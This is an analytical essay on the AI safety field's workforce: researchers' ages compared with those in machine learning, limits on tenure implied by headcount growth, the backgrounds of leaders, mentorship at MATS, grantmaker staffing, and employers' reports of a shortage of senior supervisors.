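Almost any workforce with many graduates looks young compared with the adult population. The mean age of American adults in the 2024 General Social Survey was 50, but that includes retired people. Machine learning researchers are a more useful comparison because their work is the most similar.

In February and March 2022, an interviewer spoke to 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. All but five came from lists of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The research team estimated ages by adding 22 to the number of years since each person finished a first degree, which was possible for 95 of them. The median estimated age was 30 and the mean was 31.4, with a range from 19 to 56.

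This method makes people who graduated at 25 look three years younger than they are. Graduation ages differ between countries, and only 27 of the 97 people had taken their first degree in the United States. As a rough check, the median time since starting a doctorate was six years among the 81 people who had begun one. Someone who started at 24 would now be 30, so the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by much.

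Junior people were also common in this group. The 97 included 38 doctoral students, eight postdoctoral researchers and five master's students. Fifteen were professors, but only three were full professors. Many doctoral students submit papers to conferences because they need publications to graduate. People with permanent jobs in machine learning would be an older group.

The alignment survey has a similar bias towards people early in their careers, so the two samples are easier to compare with each other than with a profession's full membership. The median age was below 30 in the alignment survey and about 30 in the machine learning survey, a difference that could be a few months or a few years. The machine learning ages were estimated, and the alignment survey gives only an unspecified majority under 30. With samples of this size, the data can't establish that alignment researchers were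 younger than machine learning researchers.

Software developers, whom safety organizations also hire, are not much older. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 65,000 people in 2024. Roughly three in five were under 35, which puts the median in the early thirties. The respondents were again online volunteers, and they included students and people learning to program, so professional developers alone would be somewhat older.

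Doctoral training partly explains why research in these subjects involves so many people in their twenties. In the US National Science Foundation's survey of people receiving research doctorates from American universities, the median age has been a little over 31 in recent years, and nearer 30 in mathematics and the physical sciences. A typical MATS fellow is therefore about the age of a doctoral student who is still some years from finishing, which would be normal in a university department.

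| Group | Date | Age | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellows | Reported in 2026 | Median 27 | Entrants to one programme |
| Alignment researchers | 2024 | Majority under 30 | About 125 volunteers from one forum |
| Machine learning researchers | 2022 | Median about 30 | Estimated from graduation dates |
| Effective altruists | 2024 | Median 31 | Most do not work on AI safety |
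| LessWrong readers | 2024 | Median 31 | Half had taken an earlier census |
| Software developers | 2024 | About 60% under 35 | Includes students and learners |
| New US doctorate holders | Recent years | Median a little over 31 | Measures age at one career step |
| Astral Codex Ten readers | 2025 | Mean 37.6 | A blog's readers, not a workforce |

Alignment researchers and people submitting papers to NeurIPS were similar in age, so the youth of AI safety researchers appears to be mostly shared with machine learning as a whole. That leaves at most a small difference in typical age to be explained by factors specific to safety, such as recruitment through student groups. Those factors could still matter, since younger machine learning researchers may be more open to safety work, and recruitment that reached older people might have made the safety workforce older than the machine learning workforce.

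Alignment researchers seem to think that they are less experienced than typical machine learning researchers, or at least that outsiders see them that way. That outside view was one of the themes when the AE Studio team used a language model to summarize respondents' written comments. The summary reports impressions of other people's impressions, but the figures on tenure point the same way. The machine learning interviewees who had begun a doctorate had typically done so six years earlier, while the typical alignment respondent had worked in alignment for less than two years. The measures differ, because the second leaves out the earlier research careers that some alignment researchers had. Even so, two 29-year-olds can have very different amounts of experience in their current work.

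A median age also says little about how many older people a field has. Machine learning can have a median age of 30 among people who submit papers and still have thousands of professors in their forties and fifties to supervise them. A doctoral student in machine learning normally has an adviser who has already guided several students through a doctorate. None of these surveys shows how many such people work in AI safety, which could have far fewer of them even with the same median age.

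## How the field's growth limits years of experience

Comparing a field's headcount today with its headcount some years ago gives an upper limit on the share of its workers who have been there since. If a field had 100 people ten years ago and has 1,000 today, at most a tenth of today's workers can have worked in it for the whole ten years. The headcounts for AI safety are rough, so any limit calculated from them is also rough.

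### The 2025 headcount

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, such as governance, policy and advocacy. For 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 and 100.

McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI web-research tool, to find organizations. After checking each organization's website, team page, LinkedIn and recent research, McAleese made "an intuitive guess" at its number of FTEs. For large companies, McAleese relied on published research and research agendas, and estimated 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

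The list also gives the year in which each organization began. The table below groups the entries by that year.

| Founded | Technical organizations | Technical FTEs | Non-technical organizations | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 or earlier | 16 | 154 | 19 | 227 |
| 2021–2022 | 23 | 232 | 6 | 67 |
| 2023–2025 | 30 | 243 | 20 | 195 |
| Total | 69 | 629 | 45 | 489 |

Of the 69 technical organizations, 53 began in 2021 or later, and they account for about three-quarters of the technical FTEs. Three of the 69 closed in 2024, which leaves 604 active FTEs. The UK's AI Security Institute, the largest technical employer on the list with 50 FTEs, opened in 2023. The non-technical organizations are somewhat older, and those founded before 2021 still have nearly half of the non-technical staff.

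A new employer can have experienced staff. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where some of them had worked on safety. Founding dates show how recently most of the jobs were created, but it is the growth in headcount that limits how many years of experience people can have in the field.

### People the count misses

A researcher at CHAI objected that the total covers only people at AI safety organizations and misses many academics who do safety research full time. The list also left out many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. It gave CHAI itself 10 FTEs, but the researcher would have estimated 18.

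McAleese agreed that the total was only a proxy for the size of the field, suggested adding an "other" category for people who do safety research part of the time, and asked readers to name missing organizations. The list also overcounted in places. It gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 non-technical FTEs, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its staff did relevant work, and McAleese's 2022 count gave the centre about five. Some of the apparent rise from 100 to 500 non-technical staff therefore comes from counting more generously, and some from including advocacy groups.

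There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for 2026. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* suggests that 1,100 may be too low and estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks. That estimate includes people whom the 2022 count of 400 left out, so comparing the two wouldn't show how fast the field has grown.

People missing from the count affect estimates of tenure only if their numbers have grown faster or slower than the rest. Academic work on safety has probably grown faster. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Given the size of the conferences, that is a rise from about 35 papers to about 1,290. If the number of authors had grown at the same rate, at most 3% of the 2025 authors could have been publishing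 on safety five years earlier.

That percentage is too low to take literally, because Silva defined safety as research on highly capable systems and put the robustness of narrower models in a separate category. A professor who spent 2020 making image classifiers harder to fool, and now does the same for chatbots, would look like a newcomer. Even so, adding academics to the headcount seems unlikely to raise the share of people who have worked in safety for a long time.

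### From a growth rate to a limit on tenure

Suppose a field has N people today and has grown by a fraction g every year. It had N/(1+g) people a year ago and N/(1+g)^T people T years ago. Anyone with at least T years in the field must have been one of them. If they have all stayed, their share of today's workforce is:

(1+g)^−T

If any have left, the share is smaller. The formula therefore gives a maximum.

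McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical headcount from 2010 to 2025 and found that it grew 21% a year. A field of 1,000 people that had grown at that rate would have had 386 people five years ago and 149 ten years ago. Therefore, at most 39% of its workers could have five years in the field, and at most 15% could have ten.

Some people do leave. If a fraction a of the workforce goes each year, only (1−a)^T of those present T years ago remain, and their share becomes:

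((1−a)/(1+g))^T

With 21% growth and 10% of workers leaving each year, 23% would have at least five years in the field and 5% would have at least ten. The 10% is an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured how many people leave AI safety each year. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. If newcomers leave more often than veterans, which is likely, the true shares lie between these figures and those calculated with no departures.

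### Why 21% is probably too low

The fitted curve overstates the field's early size because McAleese assumed that every organization had its present number of staff from the year it began. The model therefore has 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010 and 40 at Anthropic in 2021. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, while the model had about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high. Overstating the early years makes growth look slower. The 2022 version of the model, in which each organization's staff grew steadily after its founding, put growth at 28% a year.

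The limit can also be calculated without the formula, by dividing an earlier headcount by the present one. McAleese's totals of 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 mean that at most 36% of the 2025 workforce had been in the field three years earlier. This check is weak because the 2025 list was more inclusive. The technical organizations on the new list that existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs instead of 300, which would raise the three-year limit for technical staff to 64%. But that sum again assumes that each organization had its present staff in 2022, so the true 2022 figure is probably between 300 and 386.

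The result for five years is firmer. The technical organizations on the list that existed in 2020 have 154 FTEs, even counting their present staff, compared with 604 active FTEs in 2025. So at most about a quarter of the technical staff could have been at these organizations in 2020. This limit would be too low if many current staff were working on safety in 2020 somewhere not on the list, such as an ordinary university department. For ten years, the limit is 5%, because the reader remembers at most 30 people in the field at that time.

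Another reader noticed that the new list had more than doubled the estimate for 2016, and inferred that the present count might also be too low, with a true total 50% to 100% higher. McAleese attributed the revision partly to newly added organizations and partly to the simpler staffing assumption. If every year's count were too low by the same proportion, the limits on tenure wouldn't change.

Ryan Kidd of MATS separately put growth in "deployed research talent" at 25% a year in *AI safety undervalues founders*, a 2025 essay he introduced as containing "a lot of hot takes". The table below shows what each of these rates would imply if it had held steady for many years. In each cell, the first number assumes that nobody leaves the field and the second that 10% leave each year.

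| Annual growth | Where the rate comes from | At least 3 years | At least 5 years | At least 10 years | Median tenure in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Curve fitted to technical staff, 2010–2025 | 56% / 41% | 39% / 23% | 15% / 5% | 3.6 / 2.3 |
| 25% | Deployed research talent | 51% / 37% | 33% / 19% | 11% / 4% | 3.1 / 2.1 |
| 31% | Listed technical staff, 2020 and 2025 | 44% / 32% | 26% / 15% | 7% / 2% | 2.6 / 1.8 |
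| 40% | Total headcount, 2022 and 2025 | 36% / 27% | 19% / 11% | 3% / 1% | 2.1 / 1.6 |

The higher rates fit better with AE Studio's 2024 survey, in which the median alignment researcher had between one and two years of experience. At any of these rates, people with ten years in the field are rare. If the technical workforce had about 600 people in 2025, at most about 40 of them had ten years of experience based on the 31% row, and at most 30 based on the reader's memory of 2015.

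Some teams have grown much faster than the field. In January 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. On a team that triples each year, at most a third of the members have been there a year and at most a ninth have been there two years. At FAR.AI the limits would be a half and a quarter. These limits apply only to time on the team, since a team can triple by hiring people from other safety organizations, which doesn't change the field's headcount or how long its members have worked in it.

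### Why fellows are not the same as hires

By one estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year, and perhaps several hundred more would finish programmes in governance and policy. The research fellows alone would number about twice the workforce that McAleese counted in 2025. If they were all new hires, the field would roughly triple in a year, and few people in it would have much experience.

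But if each fellowship lasted three months, 2,000 to 2,500 of them would amount to only 500 to 625 FTEs over the year. The total also counts some people twice and includes others who won't take a job in the field or already have one.

The organizations in the headcount also don't have enough jobs for all the research fellows. If their 1,100 FTEs grew by 25% in a year and 10% of the staff left, they would need about 385 new people. Even if they hired only fellows, fewer than one fellow in five would get a job there. If the field had 3,000 people, the same rates would create about 1,050 openings, enough for roughly half of the fellows.

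About 80% of MATS alumni went into permanent safety work, but it is hard to generalise that rate to other fellowships. If it held for all of them, 1,600 to 2,000 fellows would join the field in 2026, more than the whole 2025 headcount. Either most programmes place a much smaller share of their fellows or the headcount misses a large part of the field, and both explanations are plausible.

The number of people trying to enter the field has also grown much faster than the number working in it. Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* puts annual growth at 1.8-fold for MATS fellowship applications and 1.25-fold for deployed research talent. Over five years, those rates would multiply applications by about 19 and working researchers by about three.

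### How growth affects age

Growth limits how long people have been in a field, but it doesn't by itself make them young. A field that doubled every year by hiring 50-year-old professors would have a median tenure of a year and an average age above 50.

The average age of a workforce is its members' average age at joining plus their average time since joining. In a field that has grown by 21% a year for a long time, the average time since joining is about five years if nobody leaves, and a little over three if 10% leave each year. The average age would therefore be between 30 and 32 if everyone joined at 27, the median age of MATS fellows, and between 48 and 50 if everyone joined at 45.

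If a field had stopped growing long ago, and its members all joined at 27 and retired at 62, their average age would be about 44. Rapid growth can therefore lower the average age by more than ten years, by keeping it close to the age at which people enter. Most entrants to AI safety programmes are in their twenties or early thirties, so growth keeps the field young. If the field recruited mainly from people in mid-career, the same growth would leave it middle-aged.

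One reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year, faster than the 21% for technical safety staff. Growth alone therefore can't explain why safety teams would have fewer experienced people than the teams building the models. Model-building teams can hire people who have worked in machine learning for decades, and safety organizations can try to do the same.

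People who are new to a field have often done research elsewhere. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) traced people who posted their first computer science paper on a large preprint server in 2024. Of these, 26,104 had already published in other fields, mostly the life sciences, medicine and engineering. The study also matched publication records for some of the people with no earlier paper on the server, and more than two-fifths of those matched already had formal publications in computer science. AI safety may draw a different mix of people, but its newcomers presumably include some experienced researchers.

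## Who leads research teams, organizations and grantmaking

Someone with twenty years of research experience in another field could in principle lead a safety team as soon as they move into AI safety. Leaders' biographies show whether this happens, but they seldom include a birth date.

### The leaders of six large organizations

Ten organizations on McAleese's 2025 list have at least 18 technical FTEs. The table below covers leaders at six of them, which together have 190 FTEs, nearly a third of the active total. It leaves out Apart Research, Goodfire, Constellation and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Adding their leaders could make the group look less or more experienced, since Goodfire began only in 2024 and the Stanford center can draw on established professors. "By" means the person may have started earlier, and a dash marks a missing date.

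| Organization | Leader | Finished education | Began safety work | First led a team or organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Henry de Zoete, director | – | By 2023 | 2014, a start-up |
| Anthropic | Jan Leike, co-lead of Alignment Science | – | By March 2018 | By July 2023 |
| METR | Beth Barnes, chief executive | – | – | By March 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Anca Dragan, head of AI Safety and Alignment | – | – | – |
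| Google DeepMind | Rohin Shah, head of AGI Safety and Alignment | 2020 | 2017 or 2018 | By December 2025 |
| MATS | Ryan Kidd, co-executive director | – | By early 2022 | Mid-2022 |
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive | 2023 | By early 2022 | May 2023 |

Marius Hobbhahn went from a beginners' programme to running an organization within about two years. He wrote on the EA Forum that he had taken part in the 2021–22 AI Safety Camp. His CV shows that he then worked part time for Epoch, a research group, and became chief executive of Apollo in May 2023 while still writing his doctoral thesis. He had studied machine learning since 2018, so he was not new to research, but the CV lists no earlier management job. He had also been a MATS fellow. According to a testimonial published by MATS, Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme, because founders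 have to know and trust one another.

Kidd moved even faster. By Kidd's own account to The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd was one of about five participants in the MATS pilot, joined the staff straight afterwards and led the programme's strategy from about mid-2022.

Shah and Leike had spent longer in the field. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, Shah began a doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) and switched to safety in his fourth year. He had worked on safety for about eight years by December 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him as head of his team at Google DeepMind. Leike was already doing safety research at DeepMind when Wiblin and Harris interviewed him for *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018). Five years later he co-led OpenAI's new Superalignment team, according to AXRP's podcast episode *24* (2023). He may have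 led a smaller team before that.

Barnes had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. METR grew out of an evaluation project she ran at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In April 2024, METR made Emma Abele executive director and Barnes head of research, which would have freed Barnes from some management. But Abele has been on leave since February 2025, according to METR's *Emma Abele*, and Barnes is now chief executive. An organization with about 31 technical staff may not have many people who can take over either job.

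AISI has hired three directors for their experience in other fields, and none of them seems to have been a safety researcher. The founding director came from the prime minister's private office and a later interim director from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the government biographies *Ollie Ilott* and *Adam Beaumont*. De Zoete took over in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He had co-founded a start-up in 2014, run it until its sale and advised a prime minister on AI.

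Other people have set AISI's technical direction. Geoffrey Irving, whom it recruited as chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* also lists earlier work on computational physics and geometry at Pixar and elsewhere, with screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *Up*. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, has worked on AI governance for longer than most people in the field. According to BusinessCloud, she co-founded GovAI and was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020. According to *Nate Burnikell*, Burnikell, a career civil servant, led AISI's technical research and evaluation teams after working on the government's pandemic response and on housing Ukrainian refugees.

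The leaders' experience varies widely. Hobbhahn and Kidd were new to both safety and management when they took charge, Shah had done safety research for years, and AISI's directors had held leadership roles elsewhere. The sample can't show which background works best, because it leaves out organizations that closed or stayed small. If inexperienced founders often fail, most of their organizations would be missing from the table.

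### What established academics add

Some academics who work on safety have far longer careers than anyone in the table is known to have. Stuart Russell joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has taught in Montreal since 1993. Dawn Song, also at Berkeley, became known for her work in computer security and won a MacArthur fellowship in 2010. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon finished his doctorate in 2006 and is known for work on game theory and AI.

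These four show that AI safety has some senior researchers. They have all supervised doctoral students for many years, but their groups are small. McAleese's list has 10 FTEs at Russell's centre, CHAI, 10 at LawZero (the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025), eight in Conitzer's group and five in Song's. That makes 33 FTEs, or about 5% of the active technical total. A CHAI researcher suggested a figure of 18 for the centre, which would bring the four groups to 41.

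The list has about 15 university groups led by professors. They average eight people each and total 126 FTEs, roughly a fifth of technical staff. Most of the remaining staff work at companies, nonprofits and government institutes, where a junior researcher's manager may never have supervised a doctorate.

A fuller count of academics would find more experienced supervisors, but they wouldn't necessarily be available to the organizations that want to hire them. A tenured professor with a laboratory and eight students is already supervising at full capacity, and a 26-year-old at a nonprofit gets little from that unless the two collaborate. Whether senior people are scarce therefore depends on whether we count all of them or only those who could supervise someone else.

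Most of these professors' experience also comes from other parts of AI. McAleese dates Song's safety group to 2020, Conitzer's to 2022 and LawZero to 2025. Russell set up CHAI earlier, in 2016, but by then he had been a professor for thirty years. They are in effect experienced entrants who kept their professorships, and they bring years of practice in running a group and supervising theses.

Google has bet that such experience carries over to safety. Anca Dragan is on leave from Berkeley to run safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Underline's *Anca Dragan* describes her Berkeley research as enabling AI agents, from robots to recommender systems, to work with and around people. AISI has also drawn on professors, including Chris Summerfield of Oxford, who is a research director there. These moves bring experience to organizations that need it, but they don't add to the total. A professor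 on leave also has less time for doctoral students and may appear on two lists of senior people.

### Managers with 10 to 20 reports

Junior colleagues benefit from a leader's experience mainly through the time they spend together. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that people at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20 people each, and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had, Kidd believed, 18 reports. These figures are secondhand, since Kidd works at neither company, and Kidd didn't say whether the OpenAI range applied to safety teams.

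Suppose a manager spends an hour a week talking to each direct report and another hour reading that person's code and drafts. Eighteen reports would take 36 hours, most of a working week, while six would take 12. A manager with 18 reports who also does research must give each of them much less than two hours a week.

Having many people report to one manager isn't always a problem, since experienced researchers may want only occasional advice and some technology companies keep teams flat by choice. But Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, so most of its members were recent arrivals. Those new to safety were learning the work under a manager who had more than a dozen other people to supervise.

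Flat teams also give fewer people the chance to learn to manage. If Anthropic's 40 technical safety staff worked in teams with 18 reports per manager, about two of them would be managers, compared with about six if each manager had six reports. A company that makes its teams larger because it has few managers will therefore train fewer new ones, which can prolong the shortage.

### A hundred mentors for 120 fellows

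Each MATS cohort has nearly as many mentors as fellows (about 100 and 120, according to its selection analysis), but mentors generally have jobs elsewhere. If every fellow got one hour of a mentor's time a week, the mentors would provide 120 hours a week, as much as three people working full time. Even five hours per fellow would equal the work of 15 full-time people.

The number of mentors also depends on how MATS organizes its research streams. Some mentors work as a group, and Kidd mentioned an Anthropic "megastream". A fellow in such a stream could officially have several mentors but get most of the advice from one. MATS's research managers also do some of the supervision. Kidd compared this with Google, where one person may direct the research while another manages the people.

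MATS does not report mentors' hours or seniority in that analysis, and there seem to be no public figures on either. According to Kidd, a committee of 20 to 40 researchers, strategists and heads of organizations rates mentor applicants and their research agendas, and MATS then adds some mentors to keep a range of research topics. Kidd mentioned no minimum number of years in the field.

Some mentors were recently fellows themselves. Marius Hobbhahn, whom MATS profiles as a mentor, took his first safety course in 2021 or 2022. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, cited Neel Nanda, another mentor, and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah as people who entered the field very young, helped define it and are still quite young. Kidd called such people prodigies, so they are presumably not typical.

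Because the field has grown, many MATS mentors have probably worked on safety for less than five years. At most 154 of the technical staff on McAleese's list could have been at their organizations since 2020. For all 100 mentors in a cohort to have that much experience, about two-thirds of those 154 people would have to be mentoring for MATS at once. The comparison is loose because some mentors work on policy or at universities that the list omits.

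The pool of mentors may also be getting less experienced. Kidd thought mentor applications might be growing by about 50% a year. In a field that grows steadily by 25% a year, the number of people with five years' experience also grows by about 25%, since it depends on how many people were in the field five years earlier. If the number of mentors grows as fast as applications, MATS will have to draw on people with less time in the field, or on established researchers who are new to it.

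Mentoring by early-career researchers may work well enough. A researcher with three years in interpretability can show a beginner how to design an experiment and spot a misleading result. Helping someone choose between research directions, or deciding when to abandon one, probably takes longer to learn.

### Who decides on grants

Grantmakers shape research by deciding which people and projects get philanthropic money, though they don't supervise the work. A rough estimate from March 2026, which took about 20 minutes to make, put their number at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers.

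Each grantmaker directs a lot of money. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year on behalf of its main funding partner. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking*, reported that the funder's technical safety team had three grant investigators handling over $140 million a year, or about $47 million each.

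Mendel came from a research job at Apollo. Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel* dates his arrival to November 2024. Around then, the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to run an experiment. Mendel urged him to think bigger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal. The two founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically verifying software and later raised money from investors at a high valuation. Mendel counts this as a success. The investors' interest suggests that the company is promising, but it doesn't yet show how much safer Theorem will make AI.

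Coefficient Giving often hires people at the start of their careers. Muehlhauser wrote that generalist roles often suit people who have just finished an undergraduate degree, or who are in or have finished graduate school, and named four colleagues hired at that stage. Within 18 months, all four had directed large sums and contributed to strategy. More senior posts, and specialist ones such as information security, usually require several years of work experience. The funder also trains beginners through a fellowship stream. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows act as junior grantmakers and help lead investigations and shape the team's strategy.

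#### The criticism

In 2025, the former head of an advocacy group examined the public profiles of AI safety staff at five funders. Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) had decided not to fund the group. One person clearly had several years' experience in politics or government, including advocacy. Five others were borderline, and ten had a little experience. Counting each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one gave the equivalent of five experts in advocacy, compared with 19 people with a research background. The critic argued that this imbalance led funders to prefer research over political work.

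The critic had an obvious stake in the matter, and the weights are arbitrary. The profiles also don't show that a researcher's background changed any particular decision. But the critic found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a conventional foundation, and that finding doesn't depend on the weights. If it is right, people who learned grantmaking within effective altruism have been teaching it to one another.

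A reader of Mendel's post thought that most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers lacked a strong understanding of the hardest problems in alignment. The reader had sent the funder a list of about ten people who did understand them. Many of them didn't want to give up research but would have been interested in distributing a budget part time. Part-time grantmaking would let a funder use experienced people's judgement without taking them away from their teams.

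These concerns are less about age than about relevant experience. A 55-year-old professor of computer science would have no more experience of lobbying than a 25-year-old with a new master's degree, while a 32-year-old congressional aide might have plenty.

#### Why funders hire this way

In 2026, an AI governance grantmaker who had also started early in their career defended the practice. They argued that senior safety people are often more useful in their current jobs. Experienced outsiders may not share the funder's priorities, and the grantmaker thought it usually better to hire someone young who does and give them time to learn. People may also learn less than expected from years of advocacy, because it takes a long time to find out whether a policy worked, and advocates often disagree about what helped.

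The argument about slow feedback also applies to grantmakers. If advocates learn little from experience because results are unclear, a young grantmaker will have the same trouble learning from a portfolio of grants. This is a reason to give experience less weight in hiring, but also to doubt that new recruits will develop good judgement on the job.

Mendel put more emphasis on a lack of candidates. When he got his offer, he was the only person still under consideration. The team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most such people prefer to stay in research. The team planned to lower its hiring bar slightly, but feared that lowering it a lot would cause diffuse, long-term damage.

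Some readers of Muehlhauser's appeal doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. One extrapolated McAleese's headcount to about 1,400 FTEs, assumed 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers for each. The reader thought this workload did not seem impossible, since one grant can support a whole organization. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied, without persuading the reader, that 1,400 was too low, that the better comparison was with everyone who could work on safety if they had funding, and that finding a founder and helping to start an organization takes far longer than renewing a grant.

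Funders therefore hire young grantmakers partly by choice, not only because senior candidates are scarce. But Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving could take on only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced managers. Julian Hazell, one of the four early hires whom Muehlhauser named, agreed that grantmakers needn't be senior, and that senior people were much harder to find.

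## What hiring managers and job advertisements show about senior staff

Other employers in AI safety also have trouble finding senior people. Much of what they have said publicly about it comes from interviews MATS conducted in 2024 and again in late 2025. Job advertisements provide a partial check on the interviews, though they are easy to misread.

### The 2024 interviews and three types of researcher

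MATS began its first study to check a common claim that AI safety was held back mainly by a lack of research leaders. In the winter and spring of 2024, it held 31 interviews of 30 minutes to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, strategists and policy experts. The resulting report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), covers only technical work because MATS wasn't confident it had heard enough from governance organizations. MATS promised interviewees anonymity and published only a "distilled consensus", so readers can't tell how many interviewees held a particular view.

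The team sorted researchers into three types. Connectors open new research directions by linking theories about advanced AI to feasible experiments. The team's examples include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Iterators advance existing directions by running many experiments and learning quickly from the results, as Neel Nanda does. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research but are most useful as managers of people and projects, helping others get more done.

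| Employer or field of work | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The team concluded that the claim about research leaders was partly right, mostly for mid-sized organizations, which began to need managers as they approached 20 staff. Small organizations usually form around a founder's ideas and have little use for a second person with different ones. Several growing organizations preferred a manager who got on well with people to one with a strong research vision, because they had found that people with strong visions tended to be worse at compromise.

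One reader objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This is a serious limit on the study, because interviews with existing organizations can't measure the need for people to found new ones. They would show little demand for connectors even if a few more connectors could have started whole new teams.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team thought the report overstated how much companies needed iterators. The team considered managers its most important hire and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. It had struggled to find anyone who had worked in research or engineering, had managed people and was keen on the team's agenda. A co-author of the report replied that the two accounts were compatible because one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. A company can therefore want more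 iterators than managers and still be held back by a lack of managers.

### The 2025 interviews and the shortage of supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organizations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies, though few of the interviews concerned governance. Teichman also analysed the interviews and wrote the report, which he describes as a synthesis of impressions. He doesn't give the number of interviews behind each finding, so the main one could rest on eight interviews or on 20.

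The finding was that technical organizations lacked senior researchers who could supervise and mentor others, so they couldn't take on many juniors even when they had money. Kidd described the same problem to The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026, saying that hiring managers had funding and vacancies but asked whether a recruit was good enough to justify the extra management work and could soon manage others.

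This is a stronger claim about leadership than MATS made in 2024. The field may have changed, since an organization with eight staff in early 2024 could easily have grown to the size at which managers become scarce. But Teichman also interviewed different people, with different questions in mind. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked.

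Governance employers described a different shortage. They met many technically strong candidates who didn't know how government worked, and they wanted people with government experience. A former civil servant could meet that need without having supervised a researcher.

AI companies also have a separate kind of safety job for engineers, building safety measures into products without making the products worse at other things. This work usually requires years of experience in the software industry. The companies fill most of these jobs from their existing engineering staff, so some experienced people move into safety jobs that were never publicly advertised.

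### Can the shortage perpetuate itself?

Teichman's findings suggest that the shortage of supervisors sustains itself. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organizations hire only people who need little supervision. Juniors who need more don't get the jobs in which they would become senior, and the field is still short of supervisors a few years later.

One person can supervise only so many people, but nobody has shown where the limit is. The 2024 co-author's figure was five to ten, while some managers at AI companies reportedly supervise 20, and MATS didn't measure quality at different team sizes. Employers can also divide the work between research leads and people managers, as Google does. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Kidd, says that a good research manager often needn't be a great researcher.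 Such managers are also hard to find, partly because most people who come to AI safety want to do research themselves.

Kidd gave some evidence that mentors are less scarce than the interviews suggest. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called mentorship the main bottleneck in the field, but also said that at least 100 and perhaps 150 would-be mentors had met MATS's standard but not got a place. MATS passes their names to other programmes. Kidd didn't make clear whether that number covered one round or several years. Many qualified people seem willing to advise a fellow for three months, but an employer needs someone to supervise a new recruit for years.

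The interviews are good evidence that employers are very selective, but weaker evidence of why. An organization with hundreds of applicants for one job can insist on someone who can work independently, even if it has plenty of supervisors. Fear of a bad hire may also matter. A reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* thought this fear led recruiters to favour people they already knew. Employers also turn away many experienced applicants, which a lack of supervisors doesn't easily explain.

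Teichman also found an exception at some larger, well-established organizations, which clearly had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't because of internal rules on headcount. Having more senior researchers wouldn't have led these employers to hire more juniors. The report doesn't name or count them, but a few big organizations employ a large part of the field, so the exception could cover many potential jobs.

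The argument is weakest in assuming that juniors don't become senior. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, reports that many organizations have responded to the shortage by training early-career staff and promoting them into senior posts. The review is about management and operations more than research, but the 2024 study's co-author similarly said that research teams often find managers among people who have been there for more than a year. A shortage of senior people may therefore speed up the careers of juniors who get in, while keeping others out.

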